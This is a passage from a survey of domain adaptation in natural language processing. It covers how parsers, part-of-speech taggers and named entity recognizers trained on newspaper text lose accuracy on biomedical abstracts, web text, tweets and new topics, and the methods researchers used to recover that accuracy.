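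A parser can improve by training on its own output, even though that output contains mistakes. McClosky and colleagues suggest that the extra trees fill some of the gaps in the WSJ counts. The trees are also better than the parser's own first choices because the reranker selected them. On the development data, the first 250,000 sentences raised the parser's score by 1.8 points, and the next 2.25 million raised it by only another 0.7.

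The F-scores on the Brown test set were as follows.

| Parser's training data | Parser alone | With WSJ reranker | With Brown reranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSJ | 82.9 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| WSJ and 2.5 million self-parsed sentences | 87.1 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| Brown | 86.7 | 88.2 | 88.4 |

With both techniques, a system trained only on newspaper text came within 0.6 points of one trained entirely on Brown. Reranking carried over well to the new text, and a reranker trained on Brown was not significantly better than the one trained on WSJ. McClosky and colleagues had expected the WSJ reranker to be more specific to that corpus, because its many features were all fitted to the parser's mistakes there.

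The same techniques also improve parsing on WSJ, where Kummerfeld and colleagues measured 92.1 for a slightly different version of the self-trained parser with the reranker. On those figures, the gap between WSJ and Brown shrank from 6.8 points to about 4.3, and errors fell by 29% on Brown and 23% on WSJ. Much of the gain on Brown therefore came from making the parser better in general, and only some of it from making the parser less dependent on its training corpus.

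Text from the target domain did not always help. When McClosky and colleagues added the system's own analyses of Brown sentences to the training data, the parser alone improved by 0.8 points, but the parser and reranker together got 0.5 points worse, and they could not explain why. Foster, Wagner and colleagues had more success in *Adapting WSJ-trained parsers to the British national corpus using in-domain self-training* (2007), where they retrained the same kind of system on WSJ plus a million of its own analyses of British National Corpus sentences. Its score rose by 1.7% on 1,000 hand-corrected sentences from that corpus and by 0.4% on WSJ. Foster and van Genabith (2008) found that reranking improved scores on the British text as well.

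The WSJ parser did much worse on conversation. It scored 74.0 on transcripts from Switchboard, a corpus of telephone calls, nearly 16 points below its score on WSJ. Reranking and self-training together raised the score to 77.0, removing about 12% of the errors, compared with 29% on Brown. The *Los Angeles Times* could provide more examples of written English, but presumably few of the false starts and repairs common in telephone calls. McClosky and colleagues thought that a component designed to handle these disfluencies would help a great deal.

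### The 2007 adaptation task

In 2007 the CoNLL conference on language learning ran a competition in adapting parsers. Teams received about 15,000 hand-analysed WSJ sentences and a large amount of unlabelled text. They had to parse abstracts from chemistry papers and could also try conversations between parents and children. For development they had 200 hand-analysed sentences from biomedical abstracts. The competition used dependency parsing, which links every word except the head of the sentence to the word it modifies. The main score was the percentage of words with the right link and label.

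Dredze, Blitzer and colleagues submitted a parser with no adaptation and came third on the chemistry abstracts with 80.2%, against the winners' 81.1%. When labels were ignored, their parser was 0.04 points behind the best result on chemistry and had the best official result on the conversations. In *Frustratingly Hard Domain Adaptation for Dependency Parsing* (2007), they concluded that no team had improved much on a good WSJ parser.

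They had tried to adapt it by removing features that seemed unlikely to transfer, giving more weight to training sentences that resembled the target text, grouping words by their behaviour in each domain, and combining several parsers. Some of these methods helped a simpler parser or one trained on less data, but none helped their best parser.

Their explanation was that the annotators of the two corpora had followed different rules. The parser's accuracy fell from 90% on WSJ to 84% on the biomedical abstracts, with the largest drops on nouns and numbers. The WSJ annotators had given noun phrases no internal structure, so in "the New York State Insurance Department" all the other words modify "Department". The biomedical annotators had marked the structure in full. In "the detoxication enzyme glutathione transferase P1-1", they marked "enzyme" as the head, but the parser attached every word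 to "P1-1", which is correct under the WSJ rules. The biomedical annotators had also labelled gene and protein names as common nouns, so the proper-noun label, which covers nearly 10% of WSJ words, almost disappeared. The organizers had made the two sets of trees consistent where they could, but evidently some differences remained.

These are changes in the labelling rule, so they don't show up in unlabelled text. To see how much noun phrases mattered, Dredze and colleagues gave a simpler parser the correct links between nouns, and its accuracy on the biomedical text rose from 78% to 87%.

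That experiment shows where the errors were, but it doesn't prove that annotation caused them, since the hint would also have helped a parser that merely didn't know the words. Unfamiliar words clearly made a difference. The error rate on the biomedical text was 4 points higher than on WSJ for links between two words that occurred in WSJ, 15 points higher if one word was unknown, and 26 points higher if both were. Dredze and colleagues attributed this to annotation too, because most of the unknown words were nouns, but the numbers fit either explanation. The competition does show that part of a measured loss can come from the scoring, since a reader who didn't care about the WSJ conventions might not regard all of the parser's answers as mistakes.

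### The 2012 web parsing task

A second competition, in 2012, largely avoided this problem. *Overview of the 2012 Shared Task on Parsing the Web* (Petrov and McDonald, 2012) describes a new treebank of web text, annotated to the same standards as a revised version of WSJ. The teams trained their parsers on about 30,000 WSJ sentences and could also use unlabelled web text. They had to use the same system for all kinds of text, and the organizers tested it on questions and answers from Yahoo, newsgroup posts, and reviews of local businesses. Eleven institutions entered 20 systems, of which 8 produced phrase trees and 12 produced dependencies.

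The table compares the organizers' baseline, a standard parser trained only on WSJ, with the best phrase-tree entry. That entry came from a team at Dublin City University and Paris 13 that included Foster.

| | WSJ | Answers | Newsgroups | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words missing from the training data | 11.5% | 27.7% | 23.1% | 29.5% |
| F-score, baseline | 88.2 | 75.9 | 78.1 | 77.2 |
| F-score, best entry | 90.5 | 82.2 | 84.3 | 84.0 |
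| Part-of-speech accuracy, best entry | 97.5% | 91.6% | 93.4% | 92.9% |

The baseline lost 11 points on average when moving from WSJ to web text, nearly twice the loss Gildea had found on Brown. The best entry still lost 7. Petrov and McDonald attribute the loss to inconsistent punctuation and capitalization, slang and technical terms, spelling mistakes, and constructions that are rare in newspapers, such as questions, commands and sentence fragments. Parsers scored lowest on answers even though reviews contained more unknown words, which suggests that sentence structure mattered as well as vocabulary. Part-of-speech tagging errors also caused parsing errors, especially in parsers that took the tags as given.

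The top five systems in each half of the competition all combined several parsers or models. Petrov and McDonald could not tell whether such combinations handled unfamiliar text better or were simply better parsers. Systems that did well on WSJ generally also did well on the web, but the best official dependency parser on web text, for example, was only seventh on WSJ. Many teams also used self-training. McClosky, Che and colleagues (2012), in *Stanford’s System for Parsing the English Web*, retrained a parser on its own analyses of web text and raised its score on e-mails from 78.3 to 80.9 and on weblogs from 83.1 to 85.3. When they applied a reranker both before and after retraining, the gain was 1.7 points on e-mails but only 0.2 on weblogs.

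The Stanford team also tested correcting the spelling before parsing. They applied 1,057 automatic corrections, such as "you" for "yuo", and spelled out 151 abbreviations. The rules changed fewer than 1% of the sentences in weblogs and 9.9% in answers. About half of the corrections only capitalized the word "i", which did not change the parser's trees. Misspellings that a simple list can fix were evidently a small part of the problem.

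The competition took place near the end of the period when statistical parsers of this kind were the best available, so its scores don't measure how well current parsers perform.

### Which errors increased

An F-score doesn't show what kinds of mistakes a parser made, and it can count one mistake several times. In "He was named chief executive officer of Applied in 1986", a parser may attach "in 1986" to "Applied" instead of to "named". The parser's tree then has four extra phrases and three missing ones, which count as seven errors. Kummerfeld and colleagues wrote a program that moves, adds and deletes phrases in a parser's tree until it matches the correct one. The program then classifies each change, so the seven errors in the example become one misplaced prepositional phrase.

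Attaching prepositional phrases in the wrong place was the largest source of error on the Wall Street Journal for all thirteen parsers that Kummerfeld and colleagues tested. Even Charniak's parser with reranking and self-training made 846 such mistakes in the 2,416 sentences of section 23.

They then ran that system on other text. It scored 92.1 on WSJ, but between 83.6 and 85.9 on the eight sections of Brown, 84.2 on weblogs and 81.2 on e-mails. (It is unclear why the Brown figures are lower than the 87.8 that McClosky and colleagues had reported for a similar system on a tenth of the same corpus.) Most kinds of error became more common, but mistakes in joining phrases with words like "and" and in attaching clauses increased disproportionately. Both were particularly common in the humour section of Brown. One of its sentences begins "She was a living doll and no mistake", where "and" doesn't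 join two similar phrases as it usually does in a newspaper. This is an example of brittleness, because the words are ordinary and an English reader has no trouble with them.

The system parsed the internal structure of noun phrases about as well in Brown as in WSJ, but much worse on the web, largely because of web addresses and telephone numbers, which don't occur in WSJ. In e-mails it also made many more mistakes on single-word phrases, often expressions of time. Kummerfeld and colleagues expected suitable training data to fix the errors on things like web addresses. They were less hopeful about ungrammatical sentences and typing errors, such as "in the next month or do", which a reader immediately understands as "or so".

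## Part-of-speech taggers on biomedical abstracts and tweets

Tagging errors caused some of the parsing errors on web text, but they seemed to matter little on newspaper text. By 2010 the best taggers correctly labelled slightly more than 97% of the words in held-out WSJ text, and many researchers believed that human annotators agreed with one another no more often than that.

Manning, in *Part-of-Speech Tagging from 97% to 100%*, argued that the 97% accuracy figure made taggers look better than they were, because it included punctuation marks and words with only one possible tag. Taggers with this accuracy got every tag right in only about 56% of sentences, and one bad mistake can ruin the parse of a whole sentence. He also warned that accuracy drops markedly when new text differs from the training text in topic, period or style.

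### Unknown words and new uses of familiar words

If a word is missing from the training text, a tagger can use only the surrounding words to choose its tag, and they often allow several. For example, Manning's tagger had no training examples of "substandard" and labelled it a noun instead of an adjective in "substandard construction", where either would fit.

A familiar word in a new use can be even harder to tag. In "a 60% slash in the common stock dividend", "slash" is a noun, but its several occurrences in the training text were all verbs. The surrounding words seldom outweigh such evidence. In a sample of 100 errors on WSJ, Manning attributed only 4.5% to unknown words and another 4.5% to new uses of familiar ones. Both kinds of error were rare because the test text came from the same newspaper as the training text. Only 2.8% of the words in the standard WSJ test set were unknown, and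 his tagger labelled about 90% of unknown words correctly.

In *Domain Adaptation with Structural Correspondence Learning*, Blitzer, McDonald and Pereira (2006) tested a tagger trained on the Wall Street Journal (WSJ) on 561 sentences from MEDLINE, a database of biomedical abstracts. About 3,000 of the 13,000 test words, or 23%, were missing from the training text. The tagger labelled 87.9% of all words correctly, but only 68.4% of the missing ones. These figures imply that unknown words account for about 7 of the 12 percentage points of error. The tagger also mislabelled about 6% of the words in its training text, at least twice its usual error rate on newspaper text.

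In one MEDLINE sentence, mutated proteins "interfere with normal signal transduction". "Signal" is an ordinary English word and a noun here, but the WSJ tagger labelled it an adjective. Its position is ambiguous, because English allows either an adjective or a noun between "normal" and another noun.

A tagger trained only on WSJ was bound to mislabel 1.8% of the test words, because the biomedical annotators had marked them with two tags that WSJ lacks. One tag was for hyphens, and the other was for common modifiers attached to the names of genes and similar entities.

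### Training on biomedical abstracts

Tateisi and Tsujii, in *Part-of-Speech Annotation of Biology Research Abstracts*, measured how much a tagger gains from biomedical training text. They labelled the GENIA corpus, a set of 2,000 MEDLINE abstracts on human blood cells and transcription factors (proteins that control gene activity). Their tagger reportedly scored 96.84% on WSJ. On 50 new abstracts it scored 83.0% without biomedical training, 96.3% after training on 670 annotated abstracts, and 98.2% after training on all 2,000. Two human annotators, whose work was the basis for the correct answers, scored 99.6% and 98.7%.

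Tateisi and Tsujii achieved much of the same improvement with a short list of terms. Biochemists and immunologists helped them compile about 600 frequent terms, with a tag for each word, and some patterns, such as one that labels "IL-" followed by a digit as a noun. When they applied the list before running a tagger that hadn't been trained on the abstracts, the tagger's score rose from 83.0% to 93.2%, a 60% reduction in errors. The list gave no further improvement once the tagger had been trained on all 2,000 abstracts.

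Tateisi and Tsujii had also changed the labelling rules. Two linguistics students first labelled some abstracts under the WSJ rules, and their chance-corrected agreement was only 86.7%. It rose to 96.4% when Tateisi and Tsujii ignored the difference between proper and common nouns. The students could not tell from the capital letters whether "NFAT" or "CD4" was a proper noun, because many ordinary biological terms start with a capital. The final rules therefore count nearly all such names as common nouns.

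Those rules count a WSJ tagger as wrong when it labels "NFAT" a proper noun, though Tateisi and Tsujii thought the distinction mattered little to a parser. They did not measure how much of the drop to 83.0% came from the new rules. The drop is also doubtful evidence of brittleness, because students without biological training had trouble labeling the text too.

### Structural correspondence learning

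Annotating hundreds of abstracts takes time and specialists, but unlabelled abstracts are plentiful. Blitzer and colleagues used them to find words that behave alike in the two domains, so that what a tagger learns about a word in one domain also applies to similar words in the other. In terms of the Ben-David bound, they tried to reduce the divergence between the domains without losing the information a tagger needs.

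"Signal" shows the idea. In MEDLINE it often comes before "required", "from" or "for", as in "essential signal for". In WSJ, "investment", "buyouts" and "jail" come before the same words, and the WSJ labels show that all of them are nouns. Adjectives rarely appear in that position, so "signal" is probably a noun too. Structural correspondence learning makes this kind of comparison for all of a tagger's features at once:

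1. Choose pivot features, which are common in both domains and behave the same way in each. Blitzer and colleagues used words that occurred more than 50 times in both collections, either as the word to be tagged or as its left or right neighbour. "The next word is 'required'" is one pivot.
2. For each pivot, train a linear classifier to predict from the other features whether the pivot is present. To predict whether the next word is "required", the classifier can use the current word and the previous one but nothing derived from the next word. The text itself contains the answers, so this step needs no annotators. Blitzer and colleagues used 100,000 unlabelled sentences from each domain. If the classifier gives "the current word is 'signal'" a positive weight, then "signal" tends to come before "required".
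3. Arrange the weights in a matrix W, with a row for each feature and a column for each pivot. "Signal" and "investment" have similar rows because they go with the same pivots. A singular value decomposition, W = UDVᵀ, finds the directions that capture most of the variation in the matrix. The first 25 columns of U, turned into rows, form a smaller matrix θ. If x is the list of features for a word in its sentence, θx is a summary of it in 25 numbers.
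4. Train the tagger on labelled WSJ text, using both x and θx as features. Compute θx in the same way for biomedical text, and run the tagger on it.

In practice, Blitzer and colleagues did the third step separately for 58 types of feature, which gave 1,450 new features, and kept the more useful half. One direction they found separated nouns, including "investors" from WSJ and "receptors" from MEDLINE, from adjectives such as "political" and "metastatic". A tagger can therefore learn from "investors" which values indicate a noun, and apply this to "receptors" without any labelled example of it.

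The table gives accuracy on the 561 MEDLINE sentences.

| Labelled training sentences | Ordinary WSJ tagger | WSJ tagger with structural correspondence learning |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 WSJ | 87.9% | 88.9% |
| 1,000 WSJ and 500 MEDLINE | 94.5% | 95.0% |
| 40,000 WSJ and 500 MEDLINE | 95.6% | 96.1% |

Without labelled MEDLINE text, the method raised accuracy by one point, removing about 8% of the errors. Most of the gain came from unknown words, where accuracy rose from 68.4% to 72.0%. A similar method that learned its extra features from unlabelled MEDLINE text alone reached 88.4% overall. Blitzer and colleagues also tried a technique closer to self-training, which had worked well for parsers, but it did no better than the ordinary tagger. They suspected that financial and biomedical text were so different that such methods introduced too many errors from the source domain.

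A tagger trained on only 500 labelled MEDLINE sentences scored 94.5%, 5.6 points higher than structural correspondence learning with 40,000 WSJ sentences. Blitzer and colleagues also ran a WSJ tagger on the MEDLINE sentences and gave its predictions to the MEDLINE tagger as extra features. With 1,000 WSJ sentences, predictions from an ordinary tagger, trained without structural correspondence learning, added nothing to the 94.5%, while predictions from a tagger trained with it added half a point. The method helped more when labels were very scarce. With 1,000 WSJ sentences and only 50 from MEDLINE, it removed 20% of the errors that remained with the ordinary tagger's predictions. Labelled biomedical sentences also teach a tagger the biomedical annotators' conventions, including the two extra tags.

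The better tags also improved parsing. Blitzer and colleagues ran a WSJ-trained dependency parser on the same MEDLINE sentences without adapting it. The parser was consistently more accurate with tags from structural correspondence learning than with tags from the ordinary tagger, and the differences were statistically significant.

Later experiments suggest that the best use of unlabelled text depends on the target domain. Schnabel and Schütze (2013), in *Towards Robust Cross-Domain Domain Adaptation for Part-of-Speech Tagging*, predicted the tags of unknown words from their spelling and their neighbours in six domains. In one version of the experiment, compressing these features with a singular value decomposition raised accuracy on unknown biomedical words from 65.3% to 74.4%, but lowered it from 52.7% to 42.0% on answers from Yahoo.

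Schnabel and Schütze also tried training only on words longer than eight letters, because long words are more likely to be formed by regular processes, as unknown words often are. Accuracy rose from 65.6% to 79.8% on the biomedical words and fell from 54.3% to 39.1% on the Yahoo answers. They found no way to predict the right cut-off from the target text, so someone with no labelled target text could easily pick a method that makes the tagger worse.

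### Shared and domain-specific features

If some labelled target text is available, a simpler method works well. *Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation* (Daumé III, 2009) describes a technique, first published in 2007, that replaces each feature with three copies: a shared one, one for the source domain and one for the target domain. If x is the original list of features, a source example becomes ⟨x, x, 0⟩ and a target example becomes ⟨x, 0, x⟩. Daumé III made the copies with a ten-line program, and any ordinary learning program can then train on both sets of examples together.

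His example uses WSJ as the source domain and computer hardware reviews as the target. "The" is a determiner in both, but "monitor" is more likely to be a verb in WSJ and a noun in the reviews. With only these two words as features, there are six copies. The table shows the features of "monitor" in each domain and weights that a tagger might learn.

| | Shared "the" | Shared "monitor" | WSJ "the" | WSJ "monitor" | Reviews "the" | Reviews "monitor" |
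|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features of "monitor" in WSJ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Features of "monitor" in a review | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Weights for determiner | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weights for verb | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weights for noun | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

To score a tag, the tagger multiplies each feature by the weight in the same column and adds up the results. "Monitor" in a review scores 1 as a noun and 0 as a verb, and in WSJ the scores are reversed, so the method can handle a change in the labelling rule. The weight for "the" is on the shared copy, so examples from either domain help to set it. The method also makes two examples from the same domain count as twice as similar as two from different domains, because they share two sets of copies instead of one. Target examples therefore influence the tagging of target text more, but source examples still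 contribute.

Daumé III tested the method on the same biomedical tagging problem, using 950,028 labelled words from the WSJ and 11,264 from biomedical text. The table gives the percentage of biomedical words that each method mislabelled.

| Method | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Train on WSJ only | 12.02% |
| Train on biomedical text only | 4.15% |
| Pool the two | 5.43% |
| Pool them, with less weight on WSJ | 4.15% |
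| Use the WSJ tagger's predictions as features | 4.14% |
| Average the WSJ and biomedical taggers' predictions, with tuned weights | 3.95% |
| Train on biomedical text, keeping the weights close to the WSJ tagger's | 3.99% |
| Copy the features | 3.61% |

Pooling the texts was worse than discarding WSJ, presumably because WSJ was 84 times larger and its examples outweighed the biomedical ones. Copying the features produced about 9% fewer errors than the weighted average, the best of the simpler methods.

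Simple methods were often about as good as feature copying across all of Daumé III's experiments, which also covered finding names, restoring capital letters and splitting sentences into phrases. He ranked feature copying first, or tied for first, in 12 of 20 comparisons. In 10 of those 12, training on one domain, pooling, reusing predictions or averaging came within 0.2 percentage points of it, though 0.2 points could still be a sizeable share of the errors where errors were already rare. In the other eight comparisons, which treated each section of the Brown corpus as its own target domain, at least one simple method was better.

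He explained that copying helps only when the domains really differ. On each of those eight sections, a system trained on the other domains did better than one trained on the small amount of text from that section, so domain-specific weights were of little use. Researchers can check for this before using the method by comparing a system trained only on source data with one trained only on target data.

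### Twitter

Many unknown words in tweets are common words with unusual spellings, unlike in biomedical abstracts, which are edited text with a specialist vocabulary. For *Named Entity Recognition in Tweets* (2011), Ritter, Clark and colleagues labelled the parts of speech in 800 randomly chosen tweets, about 16,000 words, as a step towards finding names in them. The Stanford tagger, a leading tagger trained on news, scored 80.1% on these tweets, compared with about 97% on WSJ. Giving every word its most frequent tag, with a default for unknown words, would have scored 76.0%, compared with about 90% for the same method on the Brown corpus.

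The Stanford tagger made some of its worst errors on interjections such as "yess", labelling 39% of them as common nouns and 20% as proper nouns. It also confused common and proper nouns because people on Twitter capitalize words unpredictably. Grammar was another difficulty, since tweets often leave out the subject "I" and start with a verb, as in "watchng american dad".

To deal with unusual spellings, Ritter and colleagues grouped words by the contexts in which they occurred in 52 million unlabelled tweets. One group contained about 50 spellings of "tomorrow", including "2moro", "tmrw" and "tomoz". Their tagger used these groups as features, so it could apply what it had learned about one spelling to the others.

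The groups alone helped little. The table shows how the tagger did with different labelled training texts. Ritter and colleagues always tested it on tweets left out of training.

| Labelled training text | Accuracy on tweets |
|---|---|
| 50,000 words of WSJ | 81.3% |
| 12,000 words of tweets | 85.3% |
| WSJ and 40,000 words of online chat | 86.9% |
| WSJ and tweets | 87.3% |
| WSJ, chat and tweets | 88.3% |

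Adding 12,000 words of tweets to the WSJ text raised accuracy by 6 points. Adding more than three times as many words of chat messages helped almost as much. Like tweets, they have many misspellings, abbreviations and interjections, so a tagger could learn much of what it needed for Twitter from them. The full combination made 41% fewer errors than the Stanford tagger. It mislabelled only 5% of interjections as common nouns, but it also mislabelled 12.5% of proper nouns this way, barely below the Stanford tagger's 13%.

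Even 80.1% probably overstates how well the Stanford tagger handled tweets. Ritter and colleagues had added four tags to the WSJ set, for usernames, hashtags, web addresses and the markers of reposted tweets. A simple program can identify all of these perfectly, so they corrected them in every tagger's output before scoring. The Stanford tagger therefore got credit for words that its training text could not have prepared it for, and its accuracy on the other words must have been below 80.1%. Plank found that scores also vary a good deal from one sample of tweets to another.

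Also in 2011, Kevin Gimpel and colleagues replaced the WSJ tags with a set of 25 designed for Twitter, including tags for hashtags and emoticons. Their tagger, trained on tweets, scored nearly 90%. This doesn't show that it was better than Ritter and colleagues' tagger, because the two were tested with different tags and on different tweets.

### Tagging non-standard text today

These taggers are now mainly of historical interest. A researcher can instead describe the tags to a large language model in a prompt, without training a separate tagger. Tichý, Marklová and colleagues (2026) tested this on Late Modern English text in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation*, which covers nine tasks and 48 models in total. Their prompt contained many examples and the complete tag set of CLAWS, an older tagger for English. On several of the nine tasks, including some on historical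 English without a fixed standard, the models' labels agreed closely with the reference labels. The researchers caution that each score applies to a model under a particular prompt, so the results don't amount to a general ranking of models. They also note that high overall accuracy can hide poor results on particular categories, so a model could score well and still mislabel many words that take rarer tags.

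A prompt can also include labelling conventions that older taggers had to learn from annotated examples. *PERCEPT* (2026), a corpus of Persian tweets containing English words, includes a prompt with instructions for the model to tag each English word by its role in the Persian sentence and to tag any word in a compound verb as a verb.

Labelled text from the target domain still appears to be useful. *From Traditional Taggers to LLMs* (2026) compares older taggers with language models on medieval Romance texts. Language models fine-tuned on those texts were 10.9 points more accurate than the older taggers on medieval Catalan and about 5 points more accurate on the other two collections. The fine-tuning used 80% of each collection, so some of the advantage may come from the labelled medieval text rather than the models themselves.

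## Named entity recognizers across genres and over time

A named entity recognizer has to find each name in a text and classify what it refers to, whereas a part-of-speech tagger only has to label a word like "Baghdad" as a proper noun. Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder (2003), in *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, illustrate the task with a sentence that names a person (Ekeus), an organization (the U.N.) and a place (Baghdad). Because new text mentions new people, companies and places, a recognizer constantly has to process names that were not in its training text.

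### What a recognizer relied on

Borthwick, Sterling and colleagues built the MENE recognizer for a 1998 competition and describe it in *NYU: Description of the MENE Named Entity System as Used in MUC-7*. MENE looked for seven kinds of expression: people, organizations, locations, dates, times, sums of money and percentages. Each kind had four labels, for a word that started an expression, continued it, ended it or was the whole expression. With one more label for words outside any expression, there were 4 × 7 + 1 = 29 labels. In "Jerry Lee Lewis flew to Paris", "Jerry" starts a person's name, "Lee" continues it, "Lewis" ends it, and "Paris" is a complete location.

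MENE labeled words using several kinds of evidence. It checked the form of the word, such as whether it began with a capital letter, and the two words on either side, because a word after "Mr" is probably a person's name. It also used lists, most of them downloaded from the web, including 1,245 first names and 10,300 companies. The word itself was a feature too, so MENE could memorize names from its training articles. It ignored any feature that occurred fewer than three times in those articles.

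Each pairing of a clue with a label has a weight. To score a label f for a word with the evidence h, MENE multiplies the weights of the clues that are present and divides by the total for all 29 labels:

P(f|h) = ∏ αᵢ^gᵢ(h,f) / Z(h)

Here αᵢ is the weight of feature i, gᵢ is 1 if its clue is present and its label is f and 0 otherwise, and Z(h) is the sum of the products for all labels. Suppose the products for "Paris" are 12 for a complete location, 3 for a word outside any name, and 1 for the other 27 labels together. The probability of a complete location is then 12/16 = 0.75. A search finds the most probable sequence of labels for the sentence, excluding impossible sequences such as the start of a person's name followed by the end of a location.

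Training sets the weights so that each feature's expected frequency under the model equals its frequency in the training articles. This lets MENE use imperfect lists. "Storm" can stay on the list of first names because the training articles also mention storms, and the weight on the word itself outweighs the weight on the list. But the weights also reflect the articles' subject, which for MENE was air crashes. The word "to" became weak evidence that a location followed, presumably because planes fly to places. Borthwick and colleagues thought someone writing rules by hand would consider this clue too risky.

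Most of MENE's accuracy came from learned clues. Using only the words and the section of the article they were in, it scored 88.1 on new articles about air crashes, compared with 92.2 for the full system.

### From air crashes to rocket launches

The competition was part of the seventh Message Understanding Conference (MUC-7), one of a series of evaluations sponsored by the American government. Marsh and Perzanowski (1998), in *MUC-7 Evaluation of IE Technology*, explain that all the articles used came from the New York Times News Service between January and September 1996. The training articles were about aircraft accidents. The test articles were about rocket and missile launches, and the organizers had not warned the teams of the change. Only the topic changed, while the genre, news service and period stayed the same.

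Borthwick and colleagues compared MENE with three hand-coded systems on both topics. The table gives the F-scores.

| System | How it was built | Air crashes | Rocket launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| MENE | trained | 92.2 | 84.2 |
| Proteus | hand-coded | 92.2 | 86.2 |
| Manitoba | hand-coded | 93.3 | 86.4 |
| IsoQuest | hand-coded | 96.3 | 91.6 |

MENE and Proteus scored equally well on air crashes, but on launches MENE's score fell by eight points and Proteus's by six. Proteus's hand-coding therefore helped a little, though all four systems lost accuracy. IsoQuest lost the fewest points, but the gap between its score and a perfect one more than doubled, as did MENE's.

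MENE mostly failed by missing names. Its recall fell from 89% to 78%, while precision fell only from 96% to 91%. Marsh and Perzanowski list common mistakes on one test article, about a Chinese rocket that exploded while carrying a television satellite. Systems missed "Globo", a Brazilian media company, and "Xichang", the launch site. Some labelled "Long March", the rocket, as a date.

After training on 350 articles about air crashes, MENE scored 84.2 on articles about launches, about the same as the 84.1 it scored on air crashes after training on only 40 articles. Borthwick and colleagues attributed most of the loss on launches to the change of topic. They did not train a version on launches for comparison, so some of the loss could have come from harder articles. Two human annotators had little trouble with the launch articles, however, scoring 97.0 and 97.6, while the best of the 14 competing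 systems scored 93.4.

Borthwick and colleagues also gave MENE the other systems' output as extra features, so that it could learn patterns in that output, such as Proteus's tendency to cut long names off after the first word. Adding MENE raised Proteus's score on launches from 86.2 to 88.8 but barely changed IsoQuest's. Together, the four systems scored 97.1 on air crashes and 92.0 on launches, so combining systems with different designs did not remove the effect of the new topic.

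Similar losses occurred outside this competition. In *Entity Extraction is a Boring Solved Problem – or is it?*, Vilain, Su and Lubar (2007) tested commercial and research systems on text resembling the data from MUC and a later evaluation series. The systems performed surprisingly poorly, contrary to the common opinion that the problem was solved.

### Informal text and unreliable capitals

A change of genre can also affect clues that are not tied to a topic. In *Extraction de noms propres à partir de textes variés*, Kosseim and Poibeau (2001) worked with e-mails and transcripts of telephone conversations, and found that rules developed for newspapers were generally inadequate for texts that do not follow strict writing conventions.

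Capitalization is the most obvious convention that a text can lack. When Borthwick and colleagues ran MENE on all-capitals text, apparently after training it on such text, its score fell from 92.2 to 88.2 on air crashes and from 84.2 to 78.0 on launches. The drop was tolerable on air crashes, the familiar topic, but larger on launches, probably because without capitalization MENE depended more heavily on words it had learned from crash reports.

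Capitals in tweets are often misleading. As part of their work on tagging tweets, including names, Ritter and colleagues classified the capitalization of 800 tweets. They called it uninformative if a tweet contained an uncapitalized name, or a capitalized word in mid-sentence that was not a name. About 30% of the tweets fit this description, and 8% had no capitals at all.

A recognizer trained on news learns to treat an initial capital as evidence for a name and a lowercase initial as evidence against one. It does the same in text where capitalization is unreliable, so a word capitalized for emphasis can look like a name. In a tweet that begins "Yess! Yess! Its official Nintendo announced today", the Stanford recognizer, a leading system trained on news, labelled both instances of "Yess" as organizations and "Nintendo" as a location.

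Ritter and colleagues tested the Stanford recognizer on 2,400 tweets containing 1,450 names. It found 35% of the names, and 62% of the names it proposed were right, which gives an F-score of 44. Products, films and other types that the recognizer may not have been designed to find made up only 22% of the names, too few to account for the 65% it missed. When only the three standard types (people, places and organizations) counted and the recognizer also had to assign the type, its F-score was 29.

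Their own recognizer scored 67 for finding names. It used labelled tweets, lists of names from Freebase (a public database), the same word groups as their part-of-speech tagger, and the output of a classifier that judged whether a tweet's capitals were informative. The labelled tweets probably mattered most, because the recognizer still scored 63 without the capitalization classifier and grammatical features. Adding labelled news text from the MUC competitions made the recognizer worse, although labelled newspaper text had helped the tagger.

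Deciding the type of a name was a separate difficulty. The tweet "KKTNY in 45min" does not contain enough information to show that "KKTNY" is a television programme, *Kourtney & Kim Take New York*. Looking names up in Freebase's lists often did not settle the type either. About 30% of the names were in none of the lists, because they were too new, misspelled or abbreviated, and another 35% were in more than one. "China", for example, could be a country, a band, a person or a film.

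Ritter and colleagues gathered the words around each name in 60 million unlabelled tweets. For example, "KKTNY" often occurs near "watching" and "premieres", so it is probably a television show. Their model treated each name as a mixture of the entity types Freebase allowed for it, or of all types if Freebase lacked the name, and estimated which surrounding words went with each type.

When the names were already marked, this method scored 66 at choosing among ten types, while a classifier trained on the labelled tweets scored 45. The classifier did slightly better than the method on the 436 names of people, but scored 1 on the 31 names of television programmes. Their full system, which combined both steps, scored 59 on people, places and organizations, twice the Stanford recognizer's score, but still missed half of those names.

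Web search queries provide even less context than tweets. Rüd, Ciaramita and colleagues (2011), in *Piggyback*, adapted recognizers from news to queries by submitting each word with its neighbours to a search engine and using similar contexts in the results as further evidence.

### Memorized names and new names

A recognizer can score well on familiar text partly by memorizing names. To measure how well memorization alone could work, Palmer and Day, in *A Statistical Profile of the Named Entity Task* (1997), divided collections of news articles in six languages into training and test portions and counted how many names in the test portion also occurred in training.

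| Language | All names | Organizations | Locations | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 73.2% | 46.9% | 87.1% | 42.6% |
| Portuguese | 61.3% | 56.4% | 57.4% | 47.9% |
| Japanese | 59.2% | 56.2% | 72.7% | 37.5% |
| Spanish | 48.1% | 49.8% | 71.4% | 13.7% |
| French | 23.6% | 13.4% | 45.9% | 11.2% |
| English | 21.2% | 17.7% | 42.7% | 13.3% |

Place names recur more than people's names in every language. The differences between languages partly reflect the choice of articles. The Chinese articles were very similar, and three words for China made up a fifth of their place names. The French articles came from a single issue of *Le Monde* and ranged from world politics to fashion. A high score on the Chinese collection would therefore be much weaker evidence that a system could recognize new names than a high score on the French one.

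Memorization cannot explain the best results in English. Palmer and Day took their English articles from the *Wall Street Journal* material for MUC-6, the previous competition. They estimated that a system with memorized names and a few patterns for dates and numbers would find about 38% of all expressions. Marsh and Perzanowski report that the best system in that competition found 96%. Even allowing for larger training sets and long lists of names, such systems must have identified many names from their form and context.

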